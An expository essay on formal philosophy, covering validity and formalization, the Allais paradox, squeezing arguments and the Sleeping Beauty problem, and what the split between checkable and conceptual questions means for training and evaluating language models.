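# Formal philosophy as a test of machine reasoning: what can be checked in logic, decision theory and probability puzzles, and what the results show about philosophical judgement

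## What formal philosophy is and which of its answers can be checked

Formal philosophy uses mathematics and logic to study philosophical questions. A philosopher translates a question, such as whether an argument for the existence of God works, from ordinary language into symbols that obey exact rules, then works out what follows. The symbols, axioms, rules and range of possibilities make up a formal model of the question. The method is fairly common. In *Changing Use of Formal Methods in Philosophy*, Fletcher, Knobe and colleagues examined 909 articles from six years of the journal *Philosophical Studies* between 2005 and 2019 and found that 191 relied on formal methods in their arguments. Logic's share barely changed (15.4% of articles in the late 2000s, 14.7% in the late 2010s), while the combined share of probability, statistics, causal modelling, and decision and game theory rose from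 3.0% to 9.3%. One journal is a small sample, but the rise appeared in several subfields.

The field has three main branches. Logic studies what follows from what. One of its questions, from the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, is whether it follows that there was once a time when nothing existed if each thing could fail to exist.

Decision theory is the study of which choice is rational, given what a person believes and wants. One disputed question is whether someone should cooperate with an exact copy who faces the same choice and will reason in the same way. The two choices will match, but neither causes the other, and decision theorists disagree about which of those facts should count in deciding what to do.

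Formal epistemology applies probability theory and logic to knowledge and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* opens with a well-known puzzle about whether seeing a red shirt supports the claim that all ravens are black. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", and a red shirt is an instance of that second claim. So if instances support generalizations, the shirt supports the claim that all ravens are black. The most popular reply is that it does, but so slightly that people mistake it for no support. A theorem backs this reply if we assume, among other things, that learning that all ravens are black would not change how likely a random object is to be non-black. Some philosophers reject that assumption.

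### Six terms from logic and probability

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true | If the train runs late, its passengers will miss their connections; it runs late; so they will miss them |
| Soundness | The argument is valid and its premises are true | The train argument is sound on a day when the train is late and lateness does cost the passengers their connections |
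| Consistency | All the statements in a set can be true together | "Each ticket will probably lose" is consistent with "one ticket will win"; "every ticket will lose" is not |
| Countermodel | A situation, real or invented, in which the premises are true and the conclusion false | "Some cats are black and some cats are fat, so some cats are black and fat" fails in a house with one thin black cat and one fat white one |
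| Credence | A degree of belief, as a number from 0 to 1 | Someone who thinks rain exactly as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain |
| Conditional probability | The probability of A given B: the probability of both, divided by the probability of B | If a die has landed on an even number, the probability that it shows 4, 5 or 6 is (2/6) ÷ (3/6) = 2/3 |

*The Formalization of Arguments* (Michels 2020), the source of the train example, gives two accounts of what it means for a conclusion to follow from premises. On the first, a proof leads from the premises to the conclusion by fixed rules. On the second, every formal interpretation that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true. The two accounts agree about every argument in classical first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". A proof therefore shows that an argument is valid, and a countermodel,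 an interpretation that makes the premises true and the conclusion false, shows that it is not. Finding either can take years, but once a proof is written out, a patient person or a program can check it.

Neither account determines whether an argument's premises are true, so soundness is much harder to establish than validity, and most philosophical disputes continue after the logic is settled.

### Four steps, and a check for each

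Formal philosophy has four steps: stating the informal question, choosing a formal model, deriving results inside it, and interpreting those results. The steps need quite different checks, and Aquinas's argument is short enough to show all of them.

**Stating the question.** The argument comes from the third of Aquinas's "Five Ways" of arguing for God. Its premise is that everything can fail to exist, and its conclusion is that at one time nothing existed. The question is whether the conclusion follows from the premise. Scholars can check the text to see whether Aquinas argued this, whether the translation is right, and whether the rest of his case depends on it, and they can correct each other by citing the page. Where there is no text, as with "what is knowledge?", the only test is whether the people who asked the question recognize it in its new wording.

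**Choosing a formal model.** Pettigrew (2020), in *Formal Methods*, puts the argument into first-order logic. Let C*x* mean that *x* is contingent, that is, able not to exist, and let E*xt* mean that *x* exists at time *t*. Then:

- Premise: ∀x(Cx → ∃t ¬Ext). For every contingent thing, there is some time at which it does not exist.
- Conclusion: ∃t ∀x(Cx → ¬Ext). There is some time at which no contingent thing exists.

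This translation already contains a judgement, because it turns "could fail to exist" into "at some time does not exist". Those are different ideas, since something that always exists might still have failed to exist. Aquinas asserts the link himself just before this step, so the translation is fair to him. A logic with symbols for possibility would have kept the two ideas separate. Michels lists several such decisions in any formalization, including which formal language to use, which logic to evaluate the result in, and what makes a translation adequate. Hansson (2009), in *Formalization*, adds that a formal representation is always an idealization. For example, moral philosophers commonly treat "John ought to", "it is John's duty to" and "John has an obligation to" as synonyms, although ordinary speakers sometimes accept one and reject another.

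A program can confirm that a formalization's formulas are grammatical and its premises consistent, and a philosopher can check whether it gives the obvious answer in easy cases. But there is no rule for deciding whether a formalization is faithful to the original, and philosophers often dispute which one to use.

The choice of formalization can decide whether an argument is valid. Anselm, an eleventh-century theologian, argued for God from the premise that there exists in the understanding something than which nothing greater is possible. When the philosopher David Lewis formalized the argument in 1970, as Pettigrew recounts, he found two readings of that premise. On the first, some conceivable being is, in the actual world, at least as great as anything could possibly be. The argument is then valid, but there is little reason to believe the premise. On the second, some conceivable being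 reaches that greatness in some possible world. This premise is much easier to believe, but it makes the argument invalid.

**Deriving results.** Once the two formulas about Aquinas are written down, the question of whether the second follows from the first has exactly one answer, which is no. Pettigrew's countermodel uses the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, ... as both the things and the times. Thing *x* exists at time *t* exactly when *x* is greater than *t*, so thing 5 exists at times 0 to 4 and never again. Every thing is therefore missing at some time, which makes the premise true. But at any time *t*, thing *t* + 1 exists, so no time is empty and the conclusion is false.

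The counterexample does not need to involve infinity. If two night watchmen split the shifts, each of them is off duty at some time, but there is no time when nobody is on duty. A reader can verify this without any view about God, Aquinas or the nature of time.

If the answer had been yes, the check would have been a proof, and computers now check very long proofs. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checkers had passed it. But their statement has a separate entry for whether the formal sentence correctly expresses the hypothesis, and for that the communities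 relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted the sentence.

Such vetting matters even in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also reports that OpenAI had published 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code, and that for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. A competent mathematician can usually spot a misstatement of Fermat's theorem because mathematicians agree on what the theorem is. Philosophers have no such agreement about knowledge or rational choice, so the corresponding mistake is harder to see, and sometimes it is unclear whether it is a mistake.

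These results show less about Aquinas than they may seem to. Pettigrew warns that invalidity in one logic does not show that the premise fails to support the conclusion. The argument might be valid in a richer logic, or the premise might make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. A defender could also add the missing premises, for example that all contingent things could be absent at once and that, over an infinite past, every possibility comes about at some time. The step would then be valid, and the remaining question would be whether to believe the added premises.

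Part of this step can be checked. Elementary logic is enough to show that "there is no God" does not follow from "this form of argument is invalid". No calculation bears directly on whether the added premise is plausible.

The same division appears when the formal model consists of credences. Take the "fine-tuning" argument, that the constants of physics had to fall in a narrow range for life to exist, which is unlikely by chance and likely if God wanted life. Pettigrew supposes that, before taking the existence of life into account, someone gives God's existence a credence of 0.1%, and thinks life 99% likely if God exists and 1% likely if not. The rule for conditional probability then gives

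(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09,

so this person's credence in God should rise to only about 9% (Pettigrew rounds it to 10%). The argument as people usually state it ignores the starting credence, and that is a fallacy anyone can verify. But start from 50% instead of 0.1% and the same formula returns 99%. Nobody disputes the arithmetic in either case. The arithmetic gives no help in choosing between 0.1% and 50%.

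### Checkable and conceptual questions

These examples suggest a distinction between two sorts of question, which often appear in the same paper. A checkable question can be settled by a proof, a calculation or an uncontested answer key. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question as one that has no realistically accessible correct answer and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but on which people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Whether humans have free will is an example. Cooper and colleagues add that many subjects mix the two sorts, as voting does. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy five attractive conditions at once, one of which is that no single voter dictates the result. Whether a democracy should want all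 five conditions is a conceptual question, and someone can accept the proof while rejecting one of them.

The distinction between answers that can and cannot be checked matters for AI because of how developers train language models, the AI systems such as Claude, GPT or Gemini that learn from text and answer in text. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, and the training process pushes it toward the attempts that earn a higher score, or reward. A program can compare a sum with the known result, run code against its tests or check a proof, using very little compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls this kind of score a verifiable reward, because a program decides it rather than a person or another neural network. No one can write such a program to judge whether an account of knowledge is good, so developers rely on human ratings or on a second network that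 learns to predict them. Even where a checker exists, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that its rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. Experiments in *Where and What to Reward* (2026) support this for everyday requests. On one benchmark of open-ended answers, language models trained against a verifier scored 29.9 and 35.1, while training with a learned scorer on chat requests gave 61.2. Results from chat are only a hint about philosophy, but they fit the general observation of Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, that language models are typically worse at tasks where neither experiment nor mathematics can verify the answer.

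Their own August 2026 results show the same pattern. Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of their decision-theory questions correctly, but even the best model remained well below the estimated ceiling on a test that compared models' ratings of philosophical arguments with experts' ratings. If that gap persists, AI could speed up mathematics and science while philosophy lags behind, as the computer engineer Wei Dai has long feared. We therefore need to find out how well language models do on the checkable part of philosophy, and whether doing well there is any evidence of good judgement on the rest.

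## Why no proof can settle the choice of a formal model

A proof starts from formulas and ends with a formula. The claim that a formula captures an ordinary sentence is not a formula, so no proof can end with it. Someone could write a mathematical theory of translation and prove the claim inside that theory, but whether the theory describes translation correctly would be a new informal question. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues more generally that no formal system can determine from within which formal tool to apply.

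Philosophers still have reasons for the formal models they choose, and some of them have tried to say what those reasons are.

### What makes one formal model better than another

The most influential account of formalizing a concept comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. He called it explication, which means replacing a rough concept with a more exact one that can stand in for it. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) describes two steps. The philosopher first clarifies the old concept informally, with examples of what does and does not fall under it, and then gives explicit rules for the new one. In one of Carnap's stock examples, biologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which once included whales, with one he called *piscis*, which includes only cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates.

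Carnap judged a replacement for a concept by four criteria. It should be similar to the old concept, more exact, fruitful (it should appear in many laws or theorems) and simple, with simplicity mostly a tie-breaker. All four come in degrees, and they conflict. Excluding whales from the concept of fish made it less like the everyday concept but more useful in biology. Astronomers made a similar trade in 2006 when they adopted an exact definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*. No formula determines how much similarity to give up for a given gain in fruitfulness.

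Carnap worked for years on confirmation, the relation between evidence and hypothesis behind the puzzle about ravens and red shirts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, gives his two definitions. On the absolute definition, evidence confirms a hypothesis when the hypothesis's probability given that evidence is above a fixed threshold. On the incremental definition, it does so when it raises the hypothesis's probability. The two definitions can conflict. Suppose someone rolls a fair die, and the hypothesis is that it does not show a six. Learning that the number is even lowers the hypothesis's probability from 5/6 to 2/3. With a threshold of 0.6, this evidence confirms the hypothesis on the absolute definition but counts against it on the incremental one.

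Both definitions are exact, and English speakers use "confirm" in both ways, so it makes little sense to ask which is correct. But the distinction helped with a problem raised by the philosopher Carl Hempel, who had shown that some plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap found that some of those assumptions hold only for absolute confirmation and others only for incremental confirmation, so nobody needs to accept them all for the same definition.

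The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, and that they go away when someone states them exactly. That is a good reply for confirmation, where the paradox did come from an ambiguity. It is weaker where people care about the ordinary concept itself. A jury deciding whether the defendant knew the gun was loaded gets little help from an exact concept of knowledge that reclassifies a large share of ordinary cases.

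The American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) what could justify a rule of inference. He gave a deliberately circular answer, that people trust a rule because it yields inferences they accept, and trust an inference because it follows rules they accept. When a rule and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they are less attached to, and continue until the two agree. John Rawls later named this state reflective equilibrium.

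Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda, two Czech philosophers of logic, use the method to work out the logical form of ordinary sentences. They rely mainly on two criteria. A formalization is reliable if speakers accept the arguments it makes valid, and ambitious to the extent that it makes valid the arguments speakers accept. Formalizing "Ann is an alleged thief" as "Ann is alleged and Ann is a thief" is unreliable because it implies that Ann is a thief. If "Ann runs quickly" is formalized with a single predicate, "runs-quickly", it does not imply that Ann runs, although any speaker would accept that inference. The philosopher Donald Davidson's version, "there is an event that is a running by Ann and is quick", makes the inference valid and is therefore more ambitious.

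Logicians don't always defer to ordinary speakers' judgements. Classical logic counts "if P then Q" as true whenever P is false, so "the shop is shut" implies "if the shop is open, it is on fire". Most people reject this at first. Many logicians keep the rule anyway, because it is simple and works well in mathematics. They argue that the conditional sounds odd because it would be unhelpful to say, not because it is false. Rules and judgements can also agree and still be wrong. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that some people accept the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of reds makes black more likely, both as a rule and in particular cases. Because their rule and judgements agree, neither gives them a reason to revise the other, and we know they are wrong only because probability theory gives an independent check.

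Williamson (2018), in *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method*, compares formal philosophy with the sciences that study messy systems. Ecologists' equations for foxes and rabbits ignore the vegetation and the differences between individual rabbits, but still correctly predict that the two populations rise and fall out of step. Formal models in philosophy also contain assumptions that everyone knows are false. For example, epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, usually treats people as perfect reasoners. So a counterexample alone does not displace a formal model. That takes a better model, which handles the counterexample and keeps the old model's successes. Williamson thinks this makes philosophy less fragile, because someone who drops a theory at the first counterexample can lose a true theory to a mistaken counterexample.

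One of Williamson's examples is a lottery with 100,000 numbered tickets and one winner. Suppose a person accepts any statement that is at least 95% probable. They accept that the winning number is at least 5,001, and they accept that it is at most 95,000. But they don't accept that it is between 5,001 and 95,000, because the probability of that is only 90%. The same conflict arises for every threshold except 0% and 100%, given enough tickets. Anyone can check that accepting whatever is probable enough conflicts with accepting whatever follows from things one accepts, but this doesn't show which principle to drop. The philosopher Henry Kyburg dropped the second. Many others would rather drop the first.

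### The Allais case

The theorem at the centre of decision theory leaves the same kind of choice open. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered a person who ranks gambles, and assumed four things about the ranking:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if they like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, they like X at least as much as Z.
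- **Continuity:** if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to them as Y.
- **Independence:** if they prefer X to Y, they also prefer "X with probability *p*, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability *p*, otherwise Z", whatever Z is.

According to the expected-utility theorem, anyone who satisfies all four axioms ranks gambles as if they had assigned each outcome a number, called its utility. A gamble's score is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The person always prefers the gamble with the higher score.

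In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices. The first is between 1 million dollars for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 5 million in the second. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran a version with smaller sums in 1979. In the first choice 82% of people took the sure amount, and in the second 83% took the larger, less likely prize.

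Write *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) for the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million. Preferring the sure million to the mixed gamble means

*u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.89 *u*(1) + 0.01 *u*(0), so 0.11 *u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0).

Preferring the 10% chance of 5 million to the 11% chance of 1 million means

0.10 *u*(5) + 0.90 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1) + 0.89 *u*(0), so 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0) > 0.11 *u*(1).

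These contradict each other, so no utilities whatsoever fit both choices. A lottery with 100 tickets shows where the conflict with independence comes from (prizes in millions of dollars):

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed gamble | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 11% chance of 1 million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% chance of 5 million | 0 | 5 | 0 |

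In each pair, both options have the same last column. Without that column, the two pairs are identical, so by independence a person should choose the same way in both.

All of this can be proved, but it shows only that the common choices and the axiom cannot both be rational. The statistician Leonard Savage, a defender of the axiom, made the common choices himself when he first met the problem. After laying out the tickets as above, he switched to the 11% chance of the smaller prize and said he had corrected an error. Another argument for the axiom concerns planning. If people learn, before they have to commit, that the winning ticket is among the first eleven, both pairs offer the same choice between a sure million and a 10-in-11 chance of 5 million. Someone with the common preferences will therefore want to abandon their plan in one pair or the other.

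Allais thought that the axiom was at fault, because it ignores the value of certainty. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) turns this idea into a rival formal model. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement, weighted by some function of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose the function squares the chance, and the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 1 and 2. Then:

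- The sure million scores 1, and the mixed gamble scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.
- The 10% chance of 5 million scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, and the 11% chance of 1 million scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.

Both common choices are rational under this rule. Buchak also proved a representation theorem for it, using a weaker axiom in place of independence, so both sides now have such a theorem.

We can also keep expected utility and change how we describe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million may feel much worse than simply winning nothing. With utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for 1 million, 1.2 for 5 million and −2 for nothing with regret, the mixed gamble scores 0.99, less than the sure million, and the 10% chance of 5 million scores 0.12, more than the 0.11 for an 11% chance of 1 million. Both common choices now fit expected utility. But if any difference in feeling makes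 a different outcome, no choice can break the axiom, so it can't be used to test anyone's choices.

Asking people what they think on reflection helps a little. Paul Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people kept breaking the axiom after reading arguments for and against it. In a 2022 experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, many people said they wanted to follow such axioms, and revised their gambles when they saw a conflict. That is some evidence for the axiom, but it relies on reflective equilibrium, which has the weakness Stich and Nisbett described.

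### When a proof comes close

The strongest counterexample to this pessimism is an argument about validity by the logician Georg Kreisel, which appeared in a 1967 paper according to *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021). *Squeezing arguments* (Smith 2010) explains the general idea. One finds an exact condition that is clearly sufficient for an informal concept and another that is clearly necessary, so the concept lies somewhere between the two. This is usually uninteresting. For example, everyone over seven feet is tall and everyone tall is over five feet, but many people fall in between. But if a theorem shows that whatever meets the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one, the informal concept must coincide with both.

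For arguments in first-order logic, the steps are:

1. **State the informal concept.** An argument is valid in virtue of its form if, whatever things the world contains and whatever the names and predicates pick out, the conclusion is true whenever the premises are.
2. **Find a sufficient condition.** If a standard proof system contains a proof of the conclusion from the premises, the argument is valid in this informal sense, because each rule of the system visibly preserves truth.
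3. **Find a necessary condition.** If the argument has a countermodel made of natural numbers, like the one against Aquinas, it is not valid in this sense. So every valid argument lacks such a countermodel.
4. **Close the gap.** By the completeness theorem for first-order logic, any argument without a countermodel in the natural numbers has a proof.

So the informal concept covers exactly the arguments that have proofs, even though step 1 leaves a lot vague, such as how large a collection of "things" may be.

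Hartry Field, a philosopher of logic, took this argument to show that the intuitive notion of validity matches the technical one. Smith disagrees, arguing that there is no single intuitive notion to match. People hesitate over whether "there is water in the cup, so there are H₂O molecules in it" is valid, and whether a contradiction implies everything. Step 1 already answers those questions by choosing one way to make a jumble of ideas precise. Smith adds that the choice isn't arbitrary, but others were available. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, similarly counts the reasoning about exact concepts as mathematics, but not the claim that the informal concept lies between them. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes raise a further worry from Aristotle's logic of syllogisms, which has several mathematical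 accounts of truth and meaning, so a squeeze needs some prior reason to use one of them.

Smith's reading seems right, and the result is still impressive. A fairly vague statement was enough to fix every case.

Computability is the other famous success. A function on the whole numbers is computable, informally, if someone could work out its values by following a fixed list of simple steps, with unlimited time and paper. An early candidate for an exact definition was the primitive recursive functions, roughly those a program can compute when the length of every loop is fixed before the loop starts. A short argument shows that this definition is too narrow. All such functions of one number can be listed as *f*₀, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. Let *d*(*n*) = *fₙ*(*n*) + 1. Anyone can compute *d* by finding the *n*th function, applying it to *n* and adding one. But *d* differs from each *fₙ* at the input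 *n*, so it is computable but not primitive recursive. A proof can therefore rule out a formal model, provided that everyone agrees about the case that refutes it.

In 1936 Alonzo Church proposed an exact definition of the computable functions based on a calculus of functions, and Alan Turing proposed one based on an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The definitions looked very different, but mathematicians soon proved that they pick out the same functions. Every serious definition of step-by-step computation since then has picked out those functions too. The trick with *d* fails against these definitions because some programs on the list never finish, which leaves *d* with no value to compute. The Church-Turing thesis says that the functions picked out by these definitions are exactly the computable ones.

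Smith treats the failure to find counterexamples and the agreement between definitions as evidence but not proof. The definitions could share a mistake, since they all make the same idealization, allowing unlimited time but only finitely many steps. Smith believes a squeezing argument could close this gap too, if "computable" means "computable by a step-by-step symbolic procedure". If it means "computable by some physically possible machine", the answer depends partly on physics.

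Both successes required people to agree on how to sharpen the concept and on the clear cases on either side. They also required a theorem, and sometimes there isn't one. In second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties as well as all things, no proof system captures every valid argument, so Kreisel's argument can't be completed.

For most philosophical concepts, the plausible sufficient and necessary conditions are too far apart for a theorem to show that they coincide. Knowledge requires true belief, and a belief that someone has carefully proved is presumably knowledge, but almost everything people claim to know falls between the two. So does the belief of a person who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, which most philosophers deny is knowledge. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of knowledge since Edmund Gettier published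 cases of this kind in 1963. The obvious conditions for rational preference do not coincide either. Maximizing expected utility is plausibly sufficient for rational choice, and never picking a gamble that is worse in every respect is plausibly necessary. The common pair of choices in the Allais paradox meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so no theorem can show that the two are equivalent.

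### Choosing the logic

Kreisel's argument takes classical logic for granted, but classical logic is also a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Pluralism*, an argument can be defined as valid when its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true, so which arguments are valid depends on what counts as a case. If cases must be complete and consistent, a contradiction implies everything, because it is true in no case. If cases can be inconsistent, as in paraconsistent logics, a contradiction implies much less. Logical pluralism is the view that more than one such logic is correct.

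Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, argue that proof assistants should support this kind of variety. Large libraries of computer-checked mathematics have built-in assumptions that most users never see. Mathlib, the main library for Lean, relies on classical logic and on the axiom of choice, which says that one can pick an element from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking. Some systems also set 1/0 equal to 0, so that "there is something that 1/0 equals" becomes a theorem. Benzmüller and colleagues accept that this is convenient, because (*x* + *y*)/*z* = *x*/*z* + *y*/*z* then holds even when *z* is zero. But they worry that later users, including AI systems, will take the convention for neutral mathematics. The worry is realistic, given how widely such assumptions can spread through a library. *Synthetic Differential Geometry in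 Lean* (2026) required a version of Mathlib without the axiom of choice, and the project removed the axiom from more than sixteen thousand results that had depended on it. Even the proof that two finite collections can be added in either order had used it.

Benzmüller and colleagues define many logics inside one host logic, so that a philosopher can swap the logic and see which conclusions survive, as they do with Gödel's argument for the existence of God. A monist could reply that one foundation rich enough for everything would be better. They discuss one such system, Edward Zalta's, and answer that its distinctive commitments get in the way of researchers who don't share them. But their host logic is classical. They say that it too could be swapped, and some logic will be in use at whatever level one stops.

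Few logicians now agree with Carnap, who once wrote, "let any postulates and any rules of inference be chosen arbitrarily". *Logic, Application, and Pluralism* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eleven logicians, nearly all of whom accept some form of pluralism. One opposed any version in which two logics disagree about an inference and there is no way to tell which is right. Another held that there are many useful logics because human reasoning is varied, and that this variety also limits which logics are useful. Others chose a logic according to its purpose, for instance by asking whether a computer can decide every question in it. The sample is small, but a logician can apply these constraints and others can criticize them.

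Arithmetic shows how strong the reasons for choosing a formal theory can be even when proof can't settle the choice. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel proved that, if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. One can add either the statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" or its negation as a new axiom without creating a contradiction. A proof assistant could check proofs in either resulting theory.

 

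If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent when the negation of its consistency statement is added. But the resulting theory proves "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", which mathematicians who use Peano arithmetic every day believe is false. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) therefore argues that consistency alone is too weak a guide, that there are good theoretical reasons to add the consistency statement, and that the reasons vary in strength for other undecided statements. In philosophy the reasons are usually weaker than those for adding the consistency statement, and rival formal models of the Sleeping Beauty problem have had serious defenders since 2000.

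## The Sleeping Beauty problem: a puzzle where the arithmetic is agreed and the answer is not

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a probability puzzle about a woman who loses track of time. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker named it after learning of similar cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Most philosophers learned of it from Elga (2000), *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*.

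On Sunday, researchers explain the experiment to Beauty, who is perfectly rational and believes them. They put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday for a short talk and then let her sleep until the experiment is over. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After the Monday talk, they give her a drug that returns her beliefs to what they were on Sunday night, so a Tuesday awakening feels exactly like a Monday one. When Beauty wakes up, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

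Beauty is unsure how the coin landed and what day it is. Her belief about the day is self-locating, meaning that it is about who, where or when she is rather than what the world is like. Such beliefs cause problems for the usual rules of probability, because "today is Monday" can change from false to true simply as time passes.

She could be in one of three situations: H1 (heads, and it is Monday), T1 (tails, and it is Monday) or T2 (tails, and it is Tuesday). Since heads leads to only one awakening, her credence in heads equals her credence in H1.

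### Three answers

Elga argues for 1/3, using two equalities.

1. **T1 and T2 are equally likely.** Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. She would know that she was in T1 or T2. These feel the same to her and belong to the same course of events, so she would have no reason to favour either.
2. **H1 and T1 are equally likely.** The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could leave the toss until Monday night. Suppose Beauty learned that it was Monday. Heads would then mean that a fair coin, not yet tossed, is going to land heads, and her credence in that should be 1/2.

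So all three situations are equally likely, and each has probability 1/3. People who accept this answer call themselves thirders.

Elga points out that this answer has an odd consequence. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, and she already knows that it will be 1/3 on Monday, although she expects to learn nothing in between that would rule out any way the world might be. Elga explains that the day has become relevant to her credence in heads. On Monday morning, she thinks the probability of heads is 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday. Her credence that it is Monday is 2/3, so her credence in heads is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

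David Lewis rejected that explanation in a 2001 reply. He argued that only new and relevant evidence should change a credence, and that all Beauty learns on waking is that today is Monday or Tuesday, which is irrelevant to the coin. So her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Lewis accepted the first of Elga's equalities, which splits the other half evenly between T1 and T2. If the researchers then tell Beauty that it is Monday, T2 drops out, and her credence in heads becomes

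(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, Beauty is now twice as confident of heads as of tails, even though the coin is fair and has not been tossed yet. Lewis accepted this too. He thought that learning it is Monday gives her evidence about how the toss will come out.

Double halfers hold that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and still 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, and so try to avoid both oddities. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom, 2007) defends a view of this kind and argues that it only appears to violate the ordinary rule for conditional probability. On this account, Beauty learns more than the day, because "Someone has told me today that it is Monday" was false when she woke and is now true, so Lewis's calculation of 2/3 leaves out part of her evidence.

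| Position | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, after learning it is Monday | What its critics find hard to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Credence in heads falls on waking, without news about the world |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 | Beauty expects heads from a fair coin not yet tossed |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Learning the day rules out a tails possibility and no heads possibility, yet changes nothing |

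Double halfers also need a general rule, and the best-known candidate, the Halfer Rule, gives strange results in other cases. Under this rule, people revise their beliefs about the world using only evidence that concerns the world, and ignore self-locating evidence. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a case where the researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both days. She sees the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and the drug wipes her memory in between. When she wakes and sees heads, the probability that the two coins match seems to be 1/2, because one coin tells her nothing about the other. But all she has learned about the world is that at least one coin landed heads. That leaves heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads, so the rule gives 1/3. It also gives 1/3 if she sees tails, so she would know before looking that her credence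 in a match was about to drop from 1/2 to 1/3.

### Why counting and betting do not settle it

In 100 runs of the experiment, we expect about 50 heads and 50 tails. Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, so about 50 of the 150 awakenings, or one-third, follow heads. Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but it gives 1/3 or 1/2 depending on whether we count awakenings or runs. As *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) notes, if Beauty always guesses heads, she is right about a third of the times she is asked and in half of the runs.

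Bets have the same problem. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If Beauty buys one at every awakening, she buys 150 tickets in 100 runs and collects $50, so she breaks even at about 33 cents a ticket. If she can buy only one ticket per run, she buys 100 and collects $50, so she breaks even at 50 cents.

Thirders appeal to the first kind of bet, but halfers can explain it without changing their credence. If nobody is put to sleep, and a bookmaker sells you a ticket that pays $1 on heads but charges you for it twice on tails, the fair price is 33 cents per charge, even though you still think heads has a probability of 1/2. So a fair price of 33 cents doesn't show a credence of 1/3 when the number of payments depends on the coin. A thirder can say much the same about the other bet, because the two tails awakenings share one ticket and each carries only half a stake.

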